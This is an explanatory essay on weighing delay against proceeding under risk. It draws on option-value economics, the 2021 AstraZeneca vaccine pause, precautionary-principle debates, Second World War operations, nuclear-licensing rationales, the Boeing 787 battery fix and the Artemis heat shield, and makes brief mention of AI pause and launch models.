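Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of being able to learn more before making an irreversible decision. They considered a wilderness that a developer could build on now or later. Building would destroy it permanently, while preserving it would keep both choices open. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result in the same year. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD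 defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for companies in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the option of building it later with better information, and it should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost. McDonald and Siegel found that under reasonable assumptions it may be best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost.

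The two values are easy to confuse. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net advantage of waiting. In the software example, the first is p·s·L, or $28 million, and the second is the $8 million that remains after subtracting the cost of the two-month delay. Quoting only the first therefore makes almost any delay look attractive.

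Waiting can also be irreversible, since a patient may die before the safer treatment arrives. Not every pause or trial creates a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats an older warning that an option requires a limited downside and a real decision at the end. If managers will expand a pilot project whatever the results, there is no real decision, and the pilot only slows the release.

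### When waiting costs lives

By 16 March 2021, 17 EU countries had suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Doctors had reported 30 cases of blood clots among about five million recipients, a rate no higher than in the general population. However, German authorities had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million people, more than they would have expected. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* reports that most countries resumed vaccination after about a week. In April, the European Medicines Agency listed unusual clots as a very rare side effect and said the benefits still outweighed the risks.

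The cost of this delay was illness and death. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, suggest estimating it from how many people the pause delays, how likely they are to die if infected, how common the virus is, and how many people are between their first and second doses. The answer differs greatly between groups. They cite estimates from the Winton Centre, a group in Cambridge that studies how to communicate risk, of what the vaccine would do over 16 weeks:

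- Among 100,000 people in their sixties, when the virus was widespread, it would prevent about 128 admissions to intensive care and cause 0.2 clots.
- Among 100,000 people in their twenties, when the virus was rare, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 clots.

If admissions and clots are spread evenly over the 16 weeks, a one-week pause would lead to about eight more intensive care admissions in the older group. It would prevent at most 0.2 clots, even if waiting removed the side effect entirely. In the younger group, a week's pause would lead to 0.05 more admissions and might prevent up to 1.1 clots. A clot and a stay in intensive care are not equally bad, but for people in their sixties the difference between the two numbers is so large that this hardly matters.

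A blanket pause was therefore a poor choice wherever older people were still waiting for a vaccine and infections were high. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (2021) modelled the pause in France and Italy and estimated that it would cause at least ten times as many deaths as the clots would. The model is simple, but its result held under pessimistic assumptions about the side effect. Countries with few infections or plenty of other vaccines had a better case for pausing. Several governments later chose narrower restrictions. Germany restarted with priority groups and people over 60, and Britain, which had never paused, offered people under 30 a different vaccine.

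### Testing the usual reasons for going ahead

**"We learn only in use."** This is often true. By 22 March 2021 the European database held 86 reports of the unusual clots among roughly 25 million vaccinated people, or 3.4 per million. At that rate, by the rule of three, a trial would need about 870,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. No trial before approval is that large, which is one reason regulators ask for further studies after granting a drug accelerated approval. But the argument only supports releasing to as many people as it takes to see the harm, with somebody counting cases and able to stop the release. If a company expects that releasing to 5% of its users would reveal the flaw, the argument doesn't justify releasing to everyone.

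**"Delay will not tell us more"** is a claim that s is low. In the software example, it favours releasing now only if s is below 0.5. Decision-makers can easily check the claim by asking what work people would do during the delay and which result would change the decision. The claim would have been wrong for the 737 MAX in December 2018, when Boeing was already rewriting the software. Bostrom makes the related point that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect the launch.

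Sometimes it is better to learn later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development, compares the future hazard that a pause removes with the hazard people face during it. An early pause protects more of the period that follows. But what researchers learn from today's system may not apply to its successors, and more capable systems may make the research more productive. Anyone who argues against pausing now on these grounds should be able to say when the later pause will happen.

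**"The schedule cannot move."** Someone who says this is claiming that c is very high, or that the cost of waiting jumps at a certain date. This is sometimes true. The planners of the Normandy landings had only a few days each month with suitable tides and moonlight. For most deadlines, though, someone can estimate the cost of missing them. In the software example, waiting is $8 million cheaper than releasing now, so a $5 million penalty for missing a trade fair wouldn't change the decision, but losing a $30 million contract would. A release to a few users may also be enough to meet the deadline.

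### The precautionary principle

When nobody can estimate p well, another approach is to decide in advance who has to prove what. The precautionary principle does this, but its versions differ greatly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares several in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The much stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists adopted in 1998, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even where the science is unsettled, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

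Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle. He argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because there are risks on all sides. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Expensive regulation can also harm health by making people poorer, because poorer people are less healthy. Sunstein's example is a US limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. On one estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule could kill nearly 30 people a year. On another, the figure is $50 million, and the rule would kill four. These estimates are too far apart to condemn the arsenic rule, but they do show that precaution can cause harm.

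Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong version shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. He says it doesn't demand zero risk or ignore trade-offs. This is a good answer where only the company can do the research, but it is weaker where delay is deadly, since a regulator who waits for proof that a vaccine is safe leaves people exposed to the disease.

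The European Union's version avoids much of Sunstein's objection. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, officials must examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, keep measures proportionate and review them as the science develops. They may require a producer to prove that a product is safe, but only case by case. This approach is close to the delay formula, but adds a rule about who must supply the evidence for p.

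### What expected value leaves out

In an average, one loss of $2 billion counts the same as 2,000 losses of $1 million, but a company that can't survive the large loss may easily absorb the small ones over time. A firm that takes a 2% chance of ruin 35 times has about an even chance of surviving. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, even with a small bonus for playing.

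Bostrom's simplest model compares only average life expectancy, so it can favor launching superintelligence even at a very high risk of extinction. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. When Bostrom assumes that extra years are worth less the more of them a person has, the best launch dates move later. He also counts only people now alive and leaves future generations to later work, which is a very large omission when the possible loss is extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper's case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

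The formula also needs a value for p. In the software example, the best choice changes between 1% and 2%, and few estimates are precise enough to tell those apart. One response is to choose an option that does tolerably well across the range. The National Academies guide for public officials describes a method that scores each option in several scenarios and picks the one with the best average. For flaw chances of 1%, 2% and 10%, the expected cost averages $32 million for the staged release, $46 million for waiting and $87 million for releasing now. This average treats the three chances as equally likely, which is itself a guess. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) instead identifies the rule with the best worst case for a regulator who can't predict what anyone will learn, when developers have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. That rule is a fixed tax on risky research combined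 with a hard limit on the scale of experiments.

Finally, the formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. Vaccinating people in their twenties protected their grandparents, but the young bore the higher risk of clots. In business, this problem can change the decision. Suppose the software company would go bankrupt after losing $500 million, and other people would bear the remaining $1.5 billion. For the company, p·s·L is then $7 million, below the $20 million cost of waiting. It would release now, although waiting is $8 million cheaper when everyone's losses are counted.

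## Military operations that went ahead despite known warnings

In war, waiting can raise a risk as well as lower it, because the enemy also uses the time to prepare. The delay formula omits this possibility because it assumes that waiting can only lower a risk. Early in 1944 the Allies postponed the invasion of France from May to June to build more landing craft. They got the craft, but that spring the Germans began fortifying the Normandy countryside against airborne landings, and by late May they had moved another division into the area where American paratroops were due to drop. A commander therefore has to compare the risk of going now with the risk of going later, which is often harder to estimate.

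### Calculated risk at Midway

According to the U.S. Navy's *Battle of Midway*, American codebreakers predicted in May 1942 that Japan would attack Midway, a US-held atoll in the Pacific, on 4 June. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, sent his three available aircraft carriers against a Japanese force with four. He instructed his two commanders at sea to follow "the principle of calculated risk", which meant not exposing their ships to attack by a superior force unless they had a good prospect of inflicting greater damage in return. He added that this applied even if the Japanese were already landing on the atoll.

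The instruction allowed the commanders to attack a stronger fleet, and even to lose carriers, if the exchange was likely to favour the Americans, but not to sacrifice the carriers to save Midway. Nimitz stayed ashore at Pearl Harbor and left the commanders to judge whether the odds were favourable. The U.S. Navy's *Midway's Strategic Lessons* (2013) calls the principle perhaps his most brilliant contribution to the battle because it defined the acceptable level of risk for them so briefly.

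On 4 June American aircraft wrecked all four Japanese carriers, and the Americans eventually lost one of their own. That evening Rear Admiral Raymond Spruance followed the part of the same order that limited the risks he could take. He turned his ships away from the enemy rather than risk meeting Japanese battleships in the dark, when his aircraft would have been of little use.

An article from the Navy League disputes the popular view of Midway as a "desperate gamble", and the intelligence Nimitz had supports the article's position. He knew where the Japanese were going, while they could only guess where his carriers were. Without that intelligence, the same rule would probably have required him to keep his ships out of range.

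### Prudent risk in current doctrine

In its 2012 manual on command, the US Army told officers to accept "prudent risk", a deliberate exposure to injury or loss when the commander judges that the result justifies it. *Mission Command* (2019), which replaced that manual, lists risk acceptance among its seven principles of command.

Joint doctrine, which covers operations by several services, separates risk to the mission (the chance of failing to achieve the objective) from risk to the force (the chance of losing people and equipment). The US Air Force's special operations command (AFSOC, 2023) instructs commanders to consider both in light of the importance of the objective, the time available and the expected cost. Lowering one risk often raises the other. For example, keeping paratroops at home protects them, but soldiers on a beach may be defeated without their help.

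Flounders (2017) argues that joint doctrine still confuses accidental risk with operational risk, which a commander takes to gain something, and that this makes the military look averse to both. The distinction is useful, but one decision can involve both kinds of risk. Nobody gains from a weak gearbox in a V-22 Osprey, the US military's tilt-rotor aircraft, but a commander may gain a great deal from flying the aircraft before the repair. The military has separate acceptance levels for hazards in weapons and vehicles.

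### The airborne drops in Normandy

Utah, the westernmost of the invasion's five landing beaches, had flooded ground behind it that troops could cross only on a few causeways. Two American airborne divisions, with more than 13,000 parachutists, were to drop during the night and seize the inland ends of the causeways. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the invasion's air forces, expected to lose most of the force. The supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, wrote in *Planning and Preparation*, part of his report on the campaign, that Leigh-Mallory predicted landing losses of 75 to 80% in aircraft and men. Warren (1956), in *Airborne Operations in World War II, European Theater*, an Air Force history, describes a late appeal in which Leigh-Mallory warned that anti-aircraft fire might bring down half the parachute force and 70% of the gliders.

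Eisenhower kept the airborne drops because he thought the Utah landing might fail without them. If the Germans held the causeways, the single division landing there would be trapped on the beach and suffer heavy losses. Marshes and an estuary cut Utah off from the other four beaches, so help could take days to arrive. Giving up Utah would also have delayed the capture of Cherbourg, the port the Allies needed to supply their armies.

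He did change the plan, however. In a trial landing at dawn in April, only half of the 48 gliders were fit to fly again afterward, and planners cut the first glider missions from several hundred aircraft to about 50 for each division. They chose a route that entered the peninsula from the west, away from most of the anti-aircraft guns. When the extra German division appeared in late May, planners moved the 82nd Airborne Division's drop zones closer to those of the 101st so that the two could support each other.

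Eisenhower had also rejected a bolder plan from George Marshall, the head of the US Army, to land airborne divisions some 70 miles east of Caen and supply them by air. Eisenhower objected that paratroops have no armour and can't move far once on the ground, so the Germans might destroy them before the troops from the beaches arrived. Warren thinks events proved Eisenhower right, since the Allies needed about six weeks to break out of Normandy.

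The drops caused far fewer casualties than Leigh-Mallory had feared. Eisenhower's report puts landing losses at under 10%, not counting the fighting that followed. *Approximate Casualties of the Allied Armies by Sectors*, an appendix to the Canadian official history, gives 1,259 casualties on D-Day for the 82nd and 1,240 for the 101st, together at most 19% of the force. These numbers are rough, and History of War's *American Airborne Operations on D-Day, 6 June 1944* lists 756 of the 82nd's casualties as missing.

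Leigh-Mallory wrote to Eisenhower the next day to admit that he had been wrong. *D Day*, a chapter of a Royal Air Force history, says he conceded too much, because he had also doubted that the divisions could muster even half their men for the battle. He was right about that for the 101st, which had assembled only about 2,500 of its 6,600 men by nightfall, according to *The Sixth of June*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. Those 2,500 were still enough to clear the way inland from Utah, where the division landing by sea had only 197 casualties.

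Eisenhower believed that the landing needed the drops even if they led to very heavy losses, so his decision could have been right even if Leigh-Mallory's forecast had been accurate.

### The weather and the cost of another delay

The first troops ashore on D-Day needed a low tide to clear the beach obstacles, and it had to come soon after dawn so that the naval gunners could see their targets. The paratroops needed moonlight. In early June 1944, only the 5th, 6th and 7th met both requirements. The tides would be right again on the 19th, but without a moon. Hogben, one of the forecasters, recalled that the forecasters put the odds at 13 to one against the weather also being suitable. Ideal conditions were unlikely on any date, so the commanders had to decide which shortcomings they could tolerate.

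Throughout May, Eisenhower practised the D-Day weather decision at weekly meetings. At each one, the forecasters predicted the weather for a "dummy D Day" and he decided whether to go ahead. A week later they told him whether the forecast, and therefore the decision, had been sound. This gave him a recent record of how often his forecasters were right, which few people who rely on experts have.

The forecasters disagreed about the weather for 5 June. Fleming reports in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* that the American team, which compared the current weather with past patterns, was too optimistic, while the two British teams urged delay. Early on 4 June Group Captain James Stagg, who presented the forecasts, predicted cloud too low for the air force. General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the ground troops, was willing to go anyway. Eisenhower postponed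 the landing by a day, and ships already at sea turned back. He thought the Allies' advantage on the ground was very slim and that only their control of the air made the invasion sound.

That evening Stagg forecast a break in the storms, long enough for the bombers to fly before the landing on the 6th. Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the naval commander, warned that they had half an hour to decide. If the fleet sailed for the 6th and then had to turn back again, it couldn't be ready for the 7th. The next attempt would then be on 19 June, and *The Sixth of June* sets out what that would have cost:

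- The troops would have had to leave their ships, though they already knew the plan. The army had been holding them behind barbed wire, with some 2,000 counter-intelligence staff, to keep it secret.
- The paratroops would have had to drop in darkness.
- Morale would have suffered, and the armies would have had less good campaigning weather before winter.

Leigh-Mallory still doubted that his aircraft could operate effectively. Eisenhower asked "just how long can you hang this operation on the end of a limb", and at 21:45 he decided to go. The American official history says he made the order final after a last check shortly after midnight, while the British one says he did so at a meeting at 04:15. In both accounts he looked at the forecast again while he could still recall the fleet.

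The forecast turned out to be right for the wrong reason. Stagg's team had expected the storm to move north, but it weakened and slid south-east (Mass, 2021). Rough seas caused deaths and the loss of equipment, and unexpected banks of cloud helped scatter the paratroops. The weather also helped the Allies, because the German navy had cancelled its patrols that night. As for waiting, Mental Floss' *The Meteorologists Who Helped Plan D-Day* reports that on 17 June all three teams predicted fine weather for the 19th, but a massive storm arrived instead. Eisenhower couldn't have known that, so it is evidence of his luck more than of his judgement, but the drawbacks of delay that he did know about were reason enough to go ahead.

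### Market Garden

By September 1944 the German army was retreating through Belgium, and many Allied officers thought it was close to collapse. Montgomery proposed crossing the Rhine before the Germans recovered. In Operation Market Garden, three airborne divisions would seize a series of bridges in the Netherlands, and British ground troops would drive up a corridor more than 50 miles long to reach them. The British 1st Airborne Division would take the farthest bridge, at Arnhem. Eisenhower approved the plan on 10 September, and the operation began a week later.

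The Allies already knew that German armour might be near Arnhem. Ritchie (2024) traces the warnings in *Arnhem*, a study for the Royal Air Force's historical branch. On 5 September codebreakers read an order sending parts of two armoured divisions, the 9th and 10th SS Panzer, to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. Two days later an airborne intelligence summary gave their strength as about 50 tanks. Between 11 and 14 September the Dutch resistance reported troops of the 9th at Arnhem and eventually gave specific locations.

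The early warnings had some effect. Miles Dempsey, whose army would make the ground advance, wanted to cross the Rhine farther south, at Wesel. Montgomery insisted on Arnhem but agreed to enlarge the airborne force from one division to three. The two American divisions would take the southern bridges, leaving the whole British division for Arnhem.

After that, the official estimates became more optimistic even as the Dutch reports became more precise. On 12 September an intelligence officer from the airborne army's headquarters visited the planners in Belgium and found "no direct evidence" of much beyond anti-aircraft guns. Nobody had shown that the armoured divisions had left, but two days later the 1st Airborne Division reasoned in its own summary that the Germans were so short of men that any unit able to fight must already be at the front.

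The warnings then reached Eisenhower's headquarters. *Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, says Eisenhower let his chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, go to Montgomery and ask for a second division at Arnhem, an American one if necessary. Eisenhower did not overrule Montgomery, who by Smith's post-war account "ridiculed the idea".

The plan depended heavily on the Germans being weak. The paratroops had few anti-tank weapons, so they could hold the bridge only if the opposition was light or the ground troops came quickly. Planners assumed that the Germans had no substantial reserves, so they thought the leading ground units might cover the 99 miles to the IJsselmeer, well beyond Arnhem, in two to five days. If the Germans did have such reserves, the paratroops would face a stronger enemy and wait longer for help.

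It was wrong, and the Germans surrounded and destroyed the division. *In Defense of Operation Market Garden*, an essay by the pseudonymous "Secretary of Defense Rock", says fewer than 2,500 of roughly 10,000 men got back across the Rhine. *American Heritage* puts the losses of the two American divisions at about 3,500.

### Was the intelligence ignored or too weak?

The historian Stephen Ambrose, whom Ritchie quotes, thought the British were excellent at gathering intelligence and "lousy in using it". A review in The New York Review of Books calls the planning "almost mindless". The best-known charge comes from Major Brian Urquhart, an intelligence officer who said he had shown his superiors aerial photographs of tanks near Arnhem and been dismissed. Nobody could find the photographs for decades, but in 2014 one was found in a Dutch university's collection. It shows tanks and armoured vehicles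 in a wood a few miles north of the town.

Defenders of the planners reply that the planners knew about the divisions and had reason to discount them, since both had barely escaped from Normandy with a fraction of their strength. The Pegasus Archive, a website on British airborne forces, adds that the British distrusted Dutch reports because betrayals earlier in the war had led to the capture of fifty agents. Ritchie's research supports part of this defence. Hardly any tanks were in the Arnhem area on 17 September, and most of those that fought there came from Germany or other fronts after the landings. But he finds that Montgomery and his intelligence chief, Edgar Williams, badly underestimated what the two depleted divisions could still do.

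How quickly the Germans could bring in more tanks mattered more than how many were parked near Arnhem. They had made plans for emergency units to respond to an airborne attack, and some of these were fighting within 24 hours. The Allies had little excuse for being surprised. Williams said in 1982 that the Germans always punished mistakes, and Allied troops had already learned this in Normandy and the Mediterranean. The planners neglected what they knew about how fast the German army reacted, though it would be too strong to say that they ignored the intelligence about the two divisions.

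### How the decisions differed

| | Midway | Normandy | Market Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person who decided weigh the warning? | Yes. Nimitz wrote his order around the enemy's strength. | Yes. Leigh-Mallory appealed to Eisenhower in person and in writing. | Montgomery heard it and dismissed it. Eisenhower left the choice to him. |
| Did anyone work out the cost of the alternatives? | In part. The order set a price for fighting. | Yes, for cancelling the drops and for waiting until 19 June. | Little sign of it. Montgomery rejected both Wesel and a second division at Arnhem. |
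| Was there a fallback? | The carriers could withdraw and give up the atoll. | Four other beaches if Utah failed, and evacuation if they all did. | The Allies could keep the ground won farther south. The men at Arnhem had only retreat across the river. |
| Could the operation be stopped? | Yes, until the fleets made contact. | Yes, until early on 5 June. | Yes, until the aircraft left on 17 September. |
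| Who bore the loss? | Sailors, airmen and the garrison. | Allied troops and French civilians. | Allied troops and the people of Arnhem. |

Eisenhower and Montgomery each overruled a senior officer who turned out to be partly right. Eisenhower had a reason to proceed even if the warning was correct, but Montgomery's plan for Arnhem was sound only if the warning was wrong. A decision-maker in that position needs either good evidence against the warning or a different plan, and Montgomery had neither by 14 September.

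He had a reason to hurry. The US Army history says that two weeks earlier the Allies would have found the Germans about as weak as they expected, so each day of preparation made the operation more dangerous. The Allies were also under pressure to use the airborne troops. Planners had considered eighteen operations for them without launching any, and the same history compares the idle divisions to "coins burning holes" in a pocket.

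### What carries over to product releases

A company can adopt Nimitz's method by deciding, well before the launch date, which risks it would accept for which gains. It can practise, as in the dummy D-Days, by asking its testers for predictions about minor releases and checking them afterwards. It can also set a deadline for calling off a launch and have someone review the evidence again just before it. When a manager overrules a warning, colleagues can ask whether the decision would still make sense if the warning were correct.

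The military argument that delay helps the enemy mostly doesn't apply to product releases. While an army waits in port, its plans can leak and the defenders can strengthen their positions. A rival company may release first and take customers, but that doesn't make the unreleased product more dangerous. Delaying a repair to a system already in use is closer to the military case, because attackers may find the weakness in the meantime. Fixed deadlines are also rarer in business, since most companies can postpone a launch at some expense.

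The troops in these operations were under orders, and their governments had authorized the commanders to risk the soldiers' lives. *Accountability Without Caveats* describes the note Eisenhower carried in his wallet on D-Day, taking any blame on himself if the landings failed. A company's executives may be just as willing to take the blame, but that doesn't give them the authority to impose a risk on customers who don't know about it or on people who never bought the product.

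## Writing the argument for going ahead

Once decision-makers have chosen to go ahead, they write the rationale for proceeding. It is for the person who has to sign it, the people who will bear the risk, and whoever must later judge whether the argument still holds. To be useful to them it has to answer five questions:

- What is the open risk, including the parts nobody understands?
- Why is it tolerable now, for this use and this period?
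- What is the evidence?
- Which new finding would overturn the argument?
- Who will resolve the risk, how and by when, and what happens if they fail?

A hospital that puts off a security patch could explain in a note that anyone who reaches a certain server can read patient records, and that the hospital can accept this risk until 14 March because the server has no connection to the internet, which the network team tested on 2 February. The note would add that the acceptance ends at once if the team finds an outside connection, and that staff will install the patch on the night of 13 March or, if they can't, switch the server off. This is only a few lines longer than "Low priority, patch later", and a colleague can check every part of it. The shorter note doesn't state the risk, the deadline or the plan.

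In some industries, the rationale for going ahead is part of a larger safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now write safety cases as well. In the 1970s, after a dispute about a plant in Louisiana, the US nuclear regulator worked out much of what such an argument needs.

### The River Bend decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors one at a time, but many safety questions concerned a whole class of reactors and took years to settle. Its staff could have stopped licensing until they had the answers, but they usually decided that a question was not serious enough for that and studied it while plants were built and run. There were exceptions, such as in 1975, when the NRC made some boiling-water reactors run at reduced power because of wear in their cores.

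On 23 November 1977 an appeal board inside the NRC ruled on an application by Gulf States Utilities to build two reactors at River Bend. In the decision, ALAB-444, the board required the staff's safety report on each plant to explain how every significant unresolved question bore on the operation of that particular reactor. The board wanted the public to be able to find the explanation in the safety report itself, without hunting through other documents. Schwencer (1981), in *Requests for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues*, quotes the three kinds of reason that the board had in mind:

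1. The problem has already been solved for this reactor, even if it remains open for others.
2. There is a reasonable basis for expecting a satisfactory solution before the reactor starts operating.
3. The problem won't affect safety until the reactor has run for several years, and if there is still no solution by then, other means will be available to keep continued operation from posing an undue risk.

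These are claims about a particular plant and a particular period, not claims that an accident is unlikely, so an outsider can test them against the plant's design, the research schedule or the rate at which a part ages. In the last one, the board added "if permitted at all" when it mentioned continued operation, which left open the possibility that the plant would have to shut down.

An expected solution is a good reason to grant a construction permit, because years pass before anyone loads fuel. It is no longer a good reason once the plant is ready to start. When a 1978 decision on the North Anna plant in Virginia applied ALAB-444 to operating licences, the staff had to rely more on protections already in place.

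Three weeks after the River Bend decision, Congress ordered the NRC to produce a plan for its unresolved safety issues. The staff reviewed more than 130 generic questions and by January 1979 had classified 17 as unresolved safety issues. The NRC defines these as issues involving conditions that would probably not be acceptable over a plant's whole lifetime, so each one is deferred rather than permanently accepted.

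The staff wrote a plan for each issue. Each plan described the problem and the research, and gave the grounds for letting plants keep running in the meantime, the completion date, and anything that might disrupt the schedule. Schwencer, who headed an NRC licensing branch, asked Gulf States for something similar in 1981. For each open issue at River Bend, the company had to describe its research, its interim measures, and what it would do if the research didn't produce the expected result.

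### Good and bad entries

As a guide, Schwencer enclosed the staff's review of Grand Gulf, a plant in Mississippi. Its entries vary in quality.

The reactor vessel at Grand Gulf is a clear example of a problem that takes years to matter. Neutrons from the core gradually make the vessel's steel brittle. The staff expected to finish their research well before the vessel had absorbed enough neutrons to lose much toughness. Until then, the operators had to keep within pressure limits while heating and cooling the reactor, and a monitoring programme would let engineers recheck the steel.

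Going ahead despite the risk of station blackout, the loss of all alternating current, was harder to defend because a blackout could happen on the first day. Engineers had not designed Grand Gulf to withstand one. The staff pointed to three separate outside power lines and three diesel generators, and calculated that if all of them failed, the plant could still cool its core for at least two hours. They also required emergency procedures and operator training before fuel loading. The two-hour figure lets a critic ask whether operators could restore power in that time.

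The staff began the entry on water hammer (violent pressure pulses in pipes) with a much weaker point, that plants had reported over 200 incidents since 1971 and none had released radioactive material. By itself, this would have shown only that nothing bad had happened yet. The staff also explained that the worst cases had occurred in steam generators, which Grand Gulf's type of reactor doesn't have, that special pumps kept its emergency cooling pipes full of water, and that cooling water would reach the core by a separate route if a steam or feedwater pipe did burst.

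The entry on hydrogen is inconsistent. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had produced far more of the gas than the rules assumed, and new rules would take years. Grand Gulf was therefore installing glow plugs to burn hydrogen off before it could build up, but the burning might damage essential equipment. The staff wrote in one paragraph that the analysis of that danger was still under way, and a few paragraphs later that they had reviewed and approved it.

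The staff hadn't finished reviewing one issue, the forces that steam from the relief valves exerts on the pool below. They said so, and left that issue out of their conclusion that the plant could run safely. That exception makes their other conclusions more believable, because it shows that they didn't approve everything automatically.

In ALAB-444, the appeal board required an explanation for each open issue but no deadline, so a rationale can meet every requirement and still be used to put off a repair for decades. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accuses the NRC and the industry of using rationales this way, and adds that companies seldom made changes quickly even after the NRC declared an issue resolved. The Project is a campaigning group, but the Grand Gulf review gives its complaint some support. The NRC's advisory committee had asked in November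 1974 for a study of how separate plant systems might disable one another, and seven years later the staff were still developing a method.

### The Boeing 787: returning to service without a cause

Engineers broadly understood the problems in the Grand Gulf entries, but in January 2013 nobody knew why Boeing 787 batteries were failing. On January 7 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. On January 16 a battery of the same model failed in a 787 flying over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 that day.

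Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent its contents about once in 10 million flight hours. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US accident investigators' report, the fleet had two ventings in fewer than 52,000 flight hours. At Boeing's rate, the expected number was about 0.005.

The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare the conditions of industrial use with those on an aircraft. Boeing had also relied on a single test from 2006, in which engineers drove a nail through one cell of an early version of the battery. That cell smoked, and the neighbouring cells got hotter but didn't vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell, but in Boston it spread to all eight.

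To get the aircraft flying again, Boeing and the FAA needed an argument that would hold whatever the cause turned out to be. Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described their approach at a hearing published as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013). As they didn't know the root cause, they drew up the group of things that could have produced either failure and designed against all of them. Then they assumed that a battery would fail anyway. The redesign had three layers:

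- To make cell failures rarer, Boeing insulated each cell electrically, improved drainage, narrowed the charging range and tightened quality control at the factory.
- To stop a failure from spreading, it put more insulation between the cells.
- To protect the aircraft, it sealed the battery in a stainless steel enclosure, with a titanium duct that would carry heat and gas outside.

The changes meant to prevent cell failures depend heavily on the list of suspected causes. If the real cause was missing from the list, cells might keep failing as before. The enclosure hardly depends on the list, because it has to withstand the heat, gas and pressure from a burning battery, and engineers can measure those by making a battery fail on purpose. Boeing carried out about 20 tests on the redesign, and FAA staff watched most of them.

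In the April directive that ended the grounding, the FAA (2013) acknowledged that neither the American nor the Japanese investigators had determined the cause.

Investigators never found the underlying cause of the 787 battery failures. Japan's investigators closed their inquiry in September 2014 without a definitive answer, as AINonline (2014) reported, though they suspected that low temperatures had played a part. Two months later the NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside a cell but could not establish what had caused the short, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence. If the FAA had insisted on knowing the cause before letting the 787 return to service, neither investigation would have been enough.

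In January 2014 a cell overheated in a modified 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* reports preliminary findings that the cell vented electrolyte and that the battery installation contained it as expected. So Boeing had not eliminated cell failures, but the protection against them had worked in service at least once.

An argument that a failure will be contained works only if the system can do without the part that fails, and this condition is easy to miss. An enclosure that lets a 787's battery burn is good enough only because the plane can fly without that battery. In flight, the engines drive four generators, and the battery is a backup.

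### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule first flew around the Moon on Artemis I, without a crew, and returned in December 2022 with a damaged heat shield. A capsule can't return safely from the Moon without its heat shield, so NASA had to explain the damage. The shield is five metres across and made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it heats up. The Avcoat should have worn away smoothly, but charred pieces broke off in more than 100 places, leaving some holes over an inch deep.

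In May 2024 the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024), the agency's internal watchdog, listed problems with Orion's heat shield, separation bolts and power distribution as "significant risks to the safety of the crew". It credited NASA with working on them. Engineers were then considering a new shield design and a different path through the atmosphere.

Investigators found the cause later that year. Artemis I had returned by a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dipped into the upper atmosphere, rose out of it and then made its final descent. According to NASA, the heating eased between the two dips, but the Avcoat was still hot enough inside to produce gas. Most of the material wasn't permeable, so the gas couldn't escape, and the pressure cracked the outer layer.

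NASA had tested for a skip entry before the flight, but at higher heating rates than the capsule later met. Strong heating quickly turns the surface into porous char, which lets gas out, so the tests didn't reveal a problem that appeared only under milder heating. Passing a severe test therefore doesn't always show that a design is safe in milder conditions.

The evidence for this explanation was good. After improving their test equipment, engineers reproduced the cracking on the ground. They took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests. The strongest evidence was that a few areas of the Artemis I shield happened to be permeable, and those areas had neither cracked nor lost char. They had been through the same flight as the rest of the shield, and their permeability was the main known difference. A separate review team under Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, spent three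 months on the investigation and agreed about the cause.

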